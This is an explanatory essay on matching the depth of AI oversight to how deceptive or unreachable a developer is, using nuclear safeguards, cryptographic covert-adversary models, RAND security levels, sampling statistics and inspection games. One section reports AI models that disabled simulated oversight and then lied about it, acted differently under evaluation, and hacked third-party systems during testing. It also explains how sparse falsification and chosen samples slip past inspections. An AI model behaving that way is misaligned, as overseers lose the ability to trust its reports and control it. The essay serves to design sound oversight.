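# Scaling AI Oversight to the Adversary Class Rather Than the Model

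## What does it mean to scale oversight to the adversary class?

Oversight of advanced AI means checking whether the organisations that build it are right, and truthful, about how safe and secure it is. Most rules written so far set the level of checking by how much computing power the training took, what the model can do, or how much revenue the developer earns. Scaling oversight to the adversary class means that the overseer first decides what kind of opposition to plan for (carelessness, concealment, or a government backing the developer), then chooses inspection methods that would still work against it. Security engineers routinely work this way, specifying the attacker before they design the defence.

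Suppose three developers have equally capable models and give their overseers identical safety reports. According to the report, the developer tested its model for help with building biological weapons, the model scored below the danger threshold, and the developer has no other model as strong. The first developer is a careless firm that tested a version a few weeks older than the one it released, and nobody there noticed. The second is a lying firm that ran the right tests, changed the scores because it disliked them, and left a stronger model out of the report. The third is a laboratory that answers to a government ministry. It may have done everything properly, but outsiders cannot find out because the ministry forbids inspection and the overseer has no court to turn to.

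A rule that looks only at the model treats these three alike, even though their reports provide very different amounts of evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the overseer initially puts the chance that such a model is dangerous at 20%, and that a safe model always produces a reassuring report. If the careless firm's tests would wrongly clear a dangerous model one time in four, its reassuring report lowers the chance of danger to about 6% (0.05 divided by 0.85). The lying firm would have issued a reassuring report whatever its tests showed, so the chance stays at 20%. The ministry's laboratory might wrongly clear a dangerous model anywhere from one time in four to every time, so the chance of danger is between 6% and 20%, and the overseer cannot narrow that range by visiting.

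The remedies differ too. An overseer can correct much of the careless firm's report by re-running a sample of the tests, since the firm has no reason to hand over the wrong logs. Re-running the lying firm's tests achieves little when the firm chooses which model to supply, so the overseer needs evidence the firm did not select, such as a former employee's testimony or a supplier's invoices. Even that kind of evidence may be unavailable for the ministry's laboratory.

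### The vocabulary of checking

An overseer is anyone who checks a developer's claims, such as a regulator, an outside auditor or an international inspectorate. A good check yields assurance, meaning justified confidence that the claims are true. Assurance comes in degrees. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, concedes in its safeguards glossary that it cannot give absolute assurance and aims for "credible" assurance instead. The IAEA (2022) also expects deterrence to grow with its ability to detect violations, but admits that nobody can really quantify the effect.

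*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines most of the remaining terms. Verification means checking whether one specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of training compute (computing power). Evaluation means measuring or characterising the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. Frontier AI means general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks, so the threshold rises as the field advances. A developer is a company that trains such models or significantly extends them, not one that only builds products on someone else's model.

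Other writers use these words more loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for outsiders assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying, and calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge. A company that promises "an audit" has therefore not yet committed to anything very specific.

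### Correctness and completeness

A safety report can mislead by including something false or by leaving something out. Nuclear inspectors check states' declarations for both problems. According to an IAEA training presentation, verifying a declaration's correctness gives assurance that the state has not diverted its declared nuclear material, and verifying its completeness gives assurance that the state has no undeclared material. The IAEA (2013) says it has the right and obligation to check both under comprehensive safeguards agreements, the inspection treaties that most states without nuclear weapons have signed.

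Completeness is much harder to verify than correctness, because inspectors can count only what a state shows them. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should cover completeness as well as correctness, according to a timeline published by the US Department of Energy (2021). The gap between the two is still visible in the agency's results for 2024. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use, but for another 61 it could conclude this only about declared material.

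The distinction applies readily to AI. A report is correct if the model got the reported scores under the conditions described. It is complete if the developer has no undisclosed training run, no unlisted internal model and no version with the safeguards removed. Completeness can fail without any dishonesty, because auditors can easily end up examining only what is most visible. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which auditors establish that a company's flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company, perhaps an internal research model with wider permissions.

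One way to verify that nothing is missing is compute accounting, which means matching all of a developer's computing power to the work the developer says it was used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out a framework based on the principle that if permitted activities account for every large-scale use of compute, none is left over for a forbidden one. The logic is sound, but applying it depends on knowing how much hardware exists and where it is, which a determined developer would try to hide.

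### Two features, three classes

A developer's adversary class depends on how willing it is to deceive the overseer and how able it is to resist compulsion by subpoenas, fines, searches and witnesses.

A negligent firm is within the law's reach and isn't trying to mislead anyone, but it breaks rules or makes false statements through carelessness. For planning purposes, this class also includes diligent firms, since they make mistakes too. An evasive firm is willing to deceive but remains within the law's reach. Its lawyers may delay an inquiry for years, but a judge can still order it to produce its records and an employee can still testify. A state-backed developer is one that a government owns, directs or shields, so ordinary legal compulsion may fail.

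The fourth combination is a developer that is honest but cannot be compelled. Such laboratories surely exist, but they have no class of their own here because an overseer without the power to compel has great difficulty telling them from dishonest ones, and has to plan for the worse case until other evidence turns up.

State backing is a matter of degree, and the label is easy to apply too widely. It matters to an overseer when the state protects a developer from inspectors. In a report on Chinese models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) presents China's release of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) as a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. Even if that is right, subsidy isn't protection from inspectors, and many governments subsidise firms that their own courts can order searched.

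A developer's adversary class also depends on who is overseeing it. A Chinese company is well within the reach of Chinese regulators but largely outside the reach of Californian ones, and an American laboratory working under government secrecy would look just as closed to an inspector from Beijing.

Placing a developer in the evasive class means only that the overseer wants conclusions that would hold even if the developer were lying. It doesn't accuse the developer of lying, just as a bank that counts the cash in every till isn't accusing every cashier of theft. Brundage and colleagues make their assumptions about the developer explicit. In the moderately thorough audit they describe, the auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Even a more thorough audit, they say, would not convince someone who believes that the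 company would exploit any opportunity to deceive. The trusting reader and the suspicious one have the same evidence but assume different adversaries.

Existing arrangements also make assumptions of this kind, usually without stating them. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies some power to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) aims to help implement this approach. But AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). That might be enough to oversee a careless company, but it lets an evasive one control the evidence.

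*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable licensing of high-risk AI, goes to the other extreme and treats all evidence from developers as hostile. It would require cryptographic signatures and public logs so that nobody could forge an audit or quietly edit one afterwards. These measures help against tampering, but a signature proves only that a document has not changed since it was signed, so a firm that enters a false test score before signing would still pass.

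### The developer, the thief and the machine

People who write about AI security use "adversary" for three different parties, and it's easy to confuse them. In "adversary class", the adversary is the developer in its dealings with whoever checks it.

Outside thieves and saboteurs pose a different problem because the developer is their victim, so the overseer and the developer mostly want the same thing. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and that a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the company's safeguards. Needing protection from a foreign intelligence service doesn't make a firm a state-backed developer, though the same government can both back developers and steal from others. The House Homeland Security Committee, for example, argues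 that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

The AI system itself can also be an adversary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then produced false statements about having done so. Leading models also show growing signs of situational awareness, which allows them to produce different outputs under evaluation than in deployment. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that a series of disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties' real systems during testing.

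This matters for the classes because a misbehaving model can make an honest developer's report false. If the model acts safely only during tests, the developer will report what it saw in good faith and be wrong. An overseer who discovers the error learns something about the model but little about the developer's willingness to deceive. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a proposal for outside testers working inside AI companies, treats the model and the developer separately. The risk under study is scheming, in which AI models covertly subvert their developers, while the testers try to verify or falsify the developer's claim about that risk.

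### Origins of the idea, and its place in law

The idea draws on several fields rather than a single founding text. Computer scientists contributed the model of a "Prover" who must convince a sceptical "Verifier". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* traces this model to work from 1985 and applies it to AI developers, with either a private institution or a government as the Prover. The concepts of correctness and completeness come from nuclear safeguards, and financial auditors have long distinguished error from fraud.

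Brundage and colleagues come closest to combining these. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from a short test of one system, through an audit that can catch negligence, to continuous "treaty-grade" checking meant to withstand deception, and they deliberately bring together the literature on auditing and arms control. Brundage, who now runs an institute that promotes such audits, made the case again with a law professor in Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*. They discussed moving attention from individual models to the organisations behind them, and what they called the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software recognised an emissions test. However, the levels grade audits rather than developers. The paper recommends the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the next one up for companies nearest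 the state of the art, so the choice of level again depends on capability, though it also mentions strong incentives to cut corners as a reason to go higher.

As of December 2026, no published AI law or audit standard appears to classify developers as, for example, negligent, evasive or state-backed and set the depth of inspection accordingly. California, New York and Illinois all aim their laws at frontier models and the most severe harms, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains. Illinois went furthest and will require annual independent audits from 2028. The requirement applies to companies with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It therefore treats honest and dishonest companies of the same size alike.

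The federal government's voluntary scheme draws no such distinctions either. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that six US companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. All six have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

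One US statute defines a class by the state behind it. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Defense Department from using AI from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer, or from "covered nations". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists these nations as North Korea, China, Russia and Iran. The ban also applies to contractors and to systems "subject to foreign influence or control", with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as scientific research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). This resembles the state-backed class, and "influence or control" is close to the right test. But Congress used it to decide what the Pentagon may buy, and refusing to buy a system doesn't show an overseer whether its developer's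 safety claims are true.

Documents that nobody outside government has seen may contain more. By mid-October 2026 the Trump administration had still not released its framework for frontier models, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the public did not know even which models it covered.

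## How do security engineers grade adversaries?

Before choosing a defence, security engineers write down who might attack and what those attackers want, know and can do. They call this threat modelling, and the answers can change which defence they choose. A company that worries about thieves reselling its stolen laptops can just encrypt the disks. Encryption doesn't help against a competitor who bribes the payroll clerk, because the clerk has the password. Nuclear regulators also define the attacker first, by setting a "design basis threat" that describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat.

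A threat model also defines what a claim of security means, since no system is secure against everybody. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) advises on what an organisation would have to do if it wanted to protect a given secret from an adversary of a given capability. It leaves the organisation to decide which secrets are worth the expense.

Cryptographers grade adversaries by how willing they are to break the rules. RAND, the American research organisation that published the work by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, grades them by their resources.

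### Willingness to cheat

Secure multiparty computation, a branch of cryptography, lets people who distrust one another calculate something together from private data. Two hospitals, for example, can count the patients they share without showing each other their patient lists. Their computers exchange scrambled messages according to fixed rules, called the protocol. How elaborate the protocol has to be depends on what each hospital assumes about the other.

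A semi-honest hospital runs the software exactly as written, but afterwards searches the messages for hints about the other hospital's patients. A malicious hospital may do anything, including rewriting its software to extract names, whether or not anyone will notice. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell described these as the two standard assumptions and found both unsatisfactory. Protocols designed for semi-honest parties were efficient but gave weak protection. It was possible in principle to protect against malicious parties, but very few of the protocols then known for doing so were efficient enough to use.

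They therefore defined a covert adversary as one that is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. They thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy. They called a protocol secure against covert adversaries if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with at least some fixed probability ε, the deterrence factor.

Aumann and Lindell's protocol builds on an older one by Andrew Yao, in which one party prepares an encrypted version of the calculation (a "garbled circuit") and the other party runs it. A dishonest preparer could send a rigged circuit, so Aumann and Lindell have the preparer send two. The other party opens one at random to check it, then runs the remaining one. A preparer who rigs one of the two escapes detection only if the other party opens the sound one, so ε is 1/2. With ten circuits, nine of them opened, a single rigged circuit goes undetected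 one time in ten, and ε rises to 9/10. In general, n circuits give ε = 1 − 1/n. The two-circuit version takes only about twice the work and communication of the semi-honest protocol.

A cheater who isn't caught can still learn the other side's data or bias the result. Whether a given ε deters someone from cheating depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

Covert adversaries were hard to define, and the two definitions that Aumann and Lindell rejected would cause problems for an inspector too. Under the first, an adversary is covert if nobody could distinguish its messages from an honest party's. But the honest parties may miss a difference that somebody could in principle spot. If the protocol includes a published test for suspicious messages, the cheat can read the test and work around it. The definition also offers no protection from a cheat who accepts even a one-in-a-million risk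 of exposure.

The second attempt requires the protocol to catch any cheating party with probability ε overall. A party that cheats in only 1% of runs can't be caught in more than 1% of them, so no protocol can meet this requirement if ε is larger than that. The probability has to be relative to how often the party cheats. Regulators can make the same mistake with inspection statistics. Finding violations in 1% of inspections could mean that 1% of firms cheat and inspectors catch them all, or that half of firms cheat and inspectors catch one in fifty.

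These adversaries only roughly match the three classes of developer. The closest match is between the covert adversary and the evasive firm, which is within reach of the courts and so has something to lose if an inspector catches it.

The worst match is between the semi-honest adversary and the negligent firm. A semi-honest party follows every rule and is dangerous only because it tries to learn others' secrets. A negligent firm isn't after anyone's secrets, but it breaks rules by accident, for example by testing the wrong version of a model or losing the logs. A proof that assumes everyone follows the protocol guarantees nothing when that happens. A protocol designed to catch cheating may well catch the accident, but it will flag the firm as a cheat. A developer is semi-honest if it cooperates fully with outside testers, then keeps their test questions and trains its next model on them.

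State-backed developers may be covert rather than malicious adversaries in the cryptographer's sense. A government may be as anxious to avoid exposure as any company, and Aumann and Lindell had diplomacy in mind as one setting for covert adversaries. But outsiders may have no way to punish a state's laboratory after catching it. Detection deters only when it has consequences, so an overseer has reason to plan as if such a developer would cheat regardless of the risk of being caught.

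### Resources

RAND (2024) studied what it would take to stop someone from stealing the weights of a leading AI model. It grades attackers on a single scale that combines their money, skill, staff, equipment and access to the target. The scale has five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, each with a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to defeat operations of that category. The table follows the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them.

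| Category | Staff and time | Budget for the operation, up to | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | SL3 |
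| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, one year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

The categories apply to operations rather than organisations. An untargeted attack by a capable hacker group belongs in OC2, even though the same group could mount a much more serious one. The most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

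The matching levels are cumulative. SL1 includes measures such as multifactor authentication and regular software updates. At SL2 the developer keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops, and brings in outside reviewers. At SL3 it reduces the number of people with access to the weights, gives those who still have access an interface that makes copying difficult, and sets up two independent layers of security. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme from weights to research secrets. For SL5 they list sites with no connection to outside networks, staff with security clearance, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Even then they say only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by leading states.

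These levels rest mostly on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 experts and rated 38 ways of stealing weights from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each category of attacker. It assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which the attack it prevents scored above 1. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the lower levels are more reliable than the higher ones. The cost of a state's attack is also hard to estimate, because states reuse their hacking tools and each additional attack costs far less than developing the tools did.

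The single scale works least well for insiders. A disgruntled researcher has much less money and skill than a criminal syndicate, but already has the access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar investment, though it concedes that the specific measures only partly overlap.

The categories are also becoming less distinct. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, describes how criminal marketplaces sell stolen data and network access that state hacking groups then use for espionage. AI is also weakening the link between headcount and capability. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI tools available in April 2026 made offensive hacking far more accessible to non-experts than the language models of 2025 had. RAND's earlier study had found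 that AI assistance gave human participants no statistically significant benefit. An attacker with a $1,000 budget is therefore more dangerous now than when RAND drew up the scale, and anyone who uses it should give more weight to an operation's capability than to its headcount.

### The attackers that developers plan for

Developers' safety frameworks generally require stronger protection for more capable models, and RAND observed in 2024 that they often define each level of protection by the attackers the model should be secure against. A framework can do this concisely by naming a RAND security level. The *Safety Security Framework*, an example document from the evaluation group METR, sets SL3 as the minimum, with stronger security for models that pose greater risks. A company that stopped at SL3 would be planning for criminals and insiders but not for the ordinary operations of a foreign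 intelligence agency.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of its older commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in effect since 8 July 2026, opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

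The policy is firmer on insiders. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic's security must now protect against them, and that the company recommends the whole industry do so "up to and including the CEO". Treating a company's own leadership as a possible adversary is unusual. But the recommendation concerns a chief executive who might steal or misuse a model, and such protection would do little to stop the same person from approving a misleading safety report.

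The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is part of a voluntary code through which developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The list doesn't name foreign intelligence services, so the goal must cover them only if the signatory expects attacks from them. Signatories must also explain how far their security follows relevant standards or guidance, and the Code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example.

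The EU's definition of insiders includes AI models themselves. The appendices, which are easiest to read in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, call for background checks on staff who can reach unreleased weights, and for sandboxes (closed computing environments) to stop a model copying itself out. They also forbid signatories to store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs to a model, or its outputs, without the evaluators' permission. This rule addresses the risk that a semi-honest developer would keep the test questions.

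The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. The same exemption would make no sense for honesty, since a developer can lie about a weak model as easily as about a strong one.

The Code does contain one rule that depends on the regulator's view of the developer. If the EU's AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver its full safety report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report immediately. The rule affects only a deadline, not the depth of any inspection, but it treats developers differently based on their apparent honesty, regardless of how capable their models are.

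### When the defender becomes the suspect

In each of these security schemes, the developer mostly wants the protection to work. A company that hires hackers to test its network gives them the design documents because it wants them to find the holes before a thief does. It also makes some sense for the company to choose which attackers to plan for, since it will suffer if it chooses badly, though the public may suffer more. Under oversight, the same company has reason to hope that inspectors find nothing, and it controls the logs, models and staff they would need, so it should not be allowed to choose what inspectors suspect it of.

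A technology company's influence can extend to the science used to inspect its AI systems. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on AI systems as insider threats, points out that technology companies fund or conduct much of the research on AI safety and security. It compares this to the period when tobacco companies sponsored most of the research on smoking and health.

RAND's budgets and staff numbers are a poor guide to how well a developer could deceive its overseer. An outside attacker spends most of its money getting in, but a developer is already inside. Changing a test score costs almost nothing, so a firm of twenty people can do it as easily as a firm of five thousand. Money matters more when the developer has something large to hide, such as a data centre. For most lies about models, the closest match on RAND's scale is the insider, whose strength comes from access.

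An overseer can likewise ask what evidence it would need to be confident of a particular claim if the developer belonged to a particular class. Grading operations rather than organisations, as RAND does, is also useful because a firm may be careless about most of its paperwork but evasive about the one test that decides whether it can launch a product. The overseer could then treat the firm as evasive for that test and negligent for the rest.

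Aumann and Lindell's protocol also detects cheating with at least the stated probability whatever the cheater intends, and even if the cheater has studied every rule. Overseers should want the same guarantee. It works because the party preparing the circuits has to hand them all over before the other party chooses which to open. An inspection could work the same way, with the developer first depositing sealed records of every test it ran and the overseer then choosing at random which ones to open and repeat. The EU's Code partly does this by requiring signatories to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. But the signatory draws the samples, so an evasive one could pick favorable examples and claim they were random.

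Even a perfect version of this procedure has a gap, because the standard formal definition of security allows a dishonest party to supply false input. Protocols secure against malicious adversaries guarantee the right answer for whatever data the parties supplied, but not that the data were true. If a hospital left half its patients off the list, the protocol would correctly count the overlap with the patients who remained. Similarly, random checks on deposited test records can establish correctness but not completeness, which requires evidence from outside the protocol.

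RAND says that from SL3 upwards, defenders must assume that attackers have access or abilities nobody expected, so it asks for independent layers of security. The equivalent for an overseer is to have sources of evidence that the developer can't alter together, such as the developer's own logs and its electricity supplier's bills.

Simple checks are worth doing against every class of adversary. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these attacks rely on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. Sloppy record-keeping at a developer is a similar weakness, since it leads negligent firms to make false reports by accident and helps evasive firms conceal deliberate ones.

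Catching a cheat is of limited use if you can't prove it to anyone else. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, the honest party knows that the other side cheated but can't convince a judge. A later paper, *Calling Out Cheaters*, adds a certificate that the honest party can publish as proof and that a malicious party can't forge to frame someone innocent. The paper argues that public humiliation or legal consequences are so much worse than private detection that even a small chance of being caught would deter cheating. That is probably too optimistic about companies with a lot to gain, but both properties are worth requiring of any inspection, because a regulator that accuses a firm of lying will have to persuade a court and will sometimes be wrong.

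Certificates help much less with a state-backed developer, since there may be no judge to show them to. Such a developer can also stop cooperating. The standard definition of security allows a dishonest party to collect its own result and then halt, leaving the others with nothing. The honest parties learn that the calculation failed, but they can't force anyone to finish it. RAND gives a similar warning about its own scale, which mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state. It says developers will find their weights significantly harder to protect in countries where intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home.

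## Why does the same inspection catch carelessness and miss deception?

An overseer can seldom check every record a developer keeps, so it checks a sample and judges the rest from that. Sampling works well against carelessness because a careless developer makes mistakes throughout its records, and a modest sample will include some of them. A developer that wants to deceive may need to falsify only one record, which most samples will miss. It can also disguise the false record or keep the incriminating activity out of the records.

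### The sampling rule

Suppose a developer hands over N test records, D of them are faulty, and the overseer picks n at random to re-run. Any one faulty record stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the faulty records escape independently of each other, the sample misses all of them with probability (1 − n/N)^D. An overseer willing to accept a probability b of missing everything sets the two equal and solves for n:

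n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/D))

The IAEA (1982) gives this rule in a statistics manual for its inspectors. The escapes aren't quite independent, because each faulty record that escapes takes up one of the unsampled places. The rule therefore slightly overestimates the number of checks needed, which is safer than underestimating it. The table shows the results for 1,000 records with b = 0.05.

| Faulty records among 1,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Chance that 58 checks find at least one |
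|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 15 | nearly 100% |
| 50 | about 58 | 95% |
| 10 | about 259 | 45% |
| 5 | about 451 | 26% |
| 2 | about 776 | 11% |
| 1 | 950 | 6% |

If a careless firm has made 50 mistakes, 58 checks will probably find at least one. The same 58 checks have only a 6% chance of finding a single hidden falsification, and raising that chance to 95% means re-running almost the whole archive. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on tampering in AI model files, concludes that spot-checking becomes impractical when the tampering is sparse enough. In that case, an overseer that can check everything should do so.

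The IAEA manual assumes that anyone diverting nuclear material will falsify as few items as possible. Its example is a fuel plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, from which someone wants to take 1,500 kg. The thief has to empty at least 75 containers, and inspectors who check 470 have a 95% chance of finding an empty one. The thief could instead take a fifth of the uranium from each of 375 containers, which might get past a crude test such as tipping a container to feel its weight. But with so many containers affected, inspectors would have the same 95% chance of finding one if they accurately measured 96.

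Nuclear inspectors benefit from the bulk of the material they guard, because nobody can steal 1,500 kg of uranium from one 20 kg container. But a developer can falsify a safety claim by changing a single score if one test decides whether it may release its model.

Some AI violations have to involve many records, though, so random sampling can catch them even if the developer is lying. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that inspectors examine a random sample of chips. If a forbidden training run used 1,000 of a developer's 10,000 chips, inspecting about 30 chips would give a 95% chance of finding one that took part.

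*SciCheck* (2026) tested the rule on AI training records by forging training runs with some of the computation left out, then re-running ten randomly chosen segments of each. When the forger had skipped 10% of the segments, 31–49% of the forged runs passed. At 30%, 2–4% passed, and at 50% none did. In 21 of the 22 forged runs that passed, none of the ten draws had landed on a forged segment, so almost all the misses came from chance in the sampling rather than errors in the re-running.

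### Disguised records and missing ones

The rule assumes that an inspector who looks at a faulty record will recognise the fault. If the inspector recognises each fault only with probability d, the chance of missing everything rises to about (1 − dn/N)^D. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. One such audit has a 32% chance of catching any given deficiency, and three annual audits together have a 69% chance.

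The figure for three audits holds only if each audit is a fresh chance to notice the problem. That is reasonable for a careless mistake, which one auditor may overlook and the next may see. But a well-made forgery could fool the same test every year. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested a protocol that checks AI outputs by running the work again and comparing the results. It caught every attempt to withhold evidence or substitute an answer to a different question, but most fabrications that closely resembled the real output got through, and a larger sample wouldn't have helped.

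Even checking all 1,000 records can't reveal an activity that the developer left out of them. Dresher (1962) raised this problem when the theory began, warning in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* that a violator might tamper with the population that inspectors sample. The IAEA manual says that material "not made available for inspection is clearly not safeguarded". Shavit therefore proposes to track chips from the factory, so that a developer can't buy extra ones and understate its total. Inspectors can also look for what is missing through compute accounting and, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests, infrared satellite images of possible data centres.

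The developer also must not control which records are sampled. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, designed a protocol in which the developer first registers a digital fingerprint of every record with several independent servers. A public source of random numbers, which neither the developer nor the auditor controls, then determines which records the developer must reveal. The protocol fixes a name for each audit in advance and allows only one registration under that name, because a developer could otherwise register the same data several times and show the auditor only the most favorable sample. If ten of 1,000 records are bad, a single random 10% sample misses them all 35% of the time, but a developer that secretly draws five samples can show a clean one 88% of the time.

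### How much detection deters?

An overseer that can't catch every violation may still be able to make violations a bad bet. Suppose a developer is considering hiding a failed safety test. If nobody finds out, it gains G, perhaps by launching its model on schedule. If the overseer catches it, it loses G and pays a penalty F. With a detection probability of p, its expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pF. This is negative, and a calculating firm complies, when

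p > G/(G + F)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty.

In this example, G is a hypothetical $100 million. If F is $1 million, the most that New York's RAISE Act allows for a first violation, then p must exceed 100/101, or about 0.99. If F is $1 billion, p must exceed only 100/1,100, or about 0.09. When the violation is one falsified record among 1,000, p is the share of records that the overseer checks. To deter the firm, the overseer would have to check 991 records if the fine is $1 million and 91 if it is $1 billion. A large enough penalty can therefore allow a sample to deter deception that it would usually miss.

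All of this applies differently to a negligent firm, since it never decided to cheat. A large fine may lead it to take more care, but overseers will find its mistakes mainly because there are so many of them.

If a state cannot be fined and has nothing else to lose, F is zero and the threshold is 1. Even certain detection would only take back the gain, leaving the state no worse off than if it had complied. If the state can also keep the forbidden model after inspectors find it, it gains from cheating at any detection probability. But F can include losses other than fines. Shavit points out that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Losing such an arrangement by cheating would count toward F, but that loss is much harder to estimate than a fine.

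### Inspection games

The deterrence condition treats p as fixed, but inspectors and the people they inspect respond to each other. Mathematicians model this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch or deter someone who may gain by breaking a rule. In Dresher's 1962 study for RAND, one of the first, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other side can watch the inspector come and go.

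The inspector has to be unpredictable, since a firm that knew the date of the next visit would cheat on another day. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) calculates the best schedule for one inspection in three months, when the penalty equals the gain from a single violation. The inspector should come in the first month with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. The last month gets extra weight because an early visit leaves the firm free to cheat afterwards. Under this schedule the firm expects the same gain whichever month it plans to cheat in, so studying the inspector's habits doesn't help it. That gain is still positive, so one visit with such a small penalty isn't enough to deter the firm.

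Random inspections alone don't end cheating. In Avenhaus's model of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, inspectors check just often enough that dodging the fare costs as much on average as paying it, and enough passengers dodge for the fines to cover the cost of the checks. If everybody paid, the checks would waste money and the inspectors would cut back, making dodging attractive again.

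For the same reason, raising the penalty may not improve compliance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that checks its work. A larger penalty leads the auditor to check less often, while the rate of compliance depends only on the auditor's own costs and benefits. Similarly, a regulator that sent fewer inspectors after fines rose might see no improvement in compliance.

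In 1966 Michael Maschler proposed a solution now known as inspector leadership. The inspector announces how often it will inspect, but not when, and commits to that rate. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" that decides each period, with a verifiable probability, whether an inspection takes place. Once the announced rate is slightly above the deterrence threshold, complying is the firm's best response. In von Stengel's model the inspector inspects at the same rate as before but is better off, because the firm obeys the law as long as inspections remain. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir argue in *Inspection Games* (1995) that this kind of leadership naturally suits inspection, since inspectors, unlike violators, can state their policy openly.

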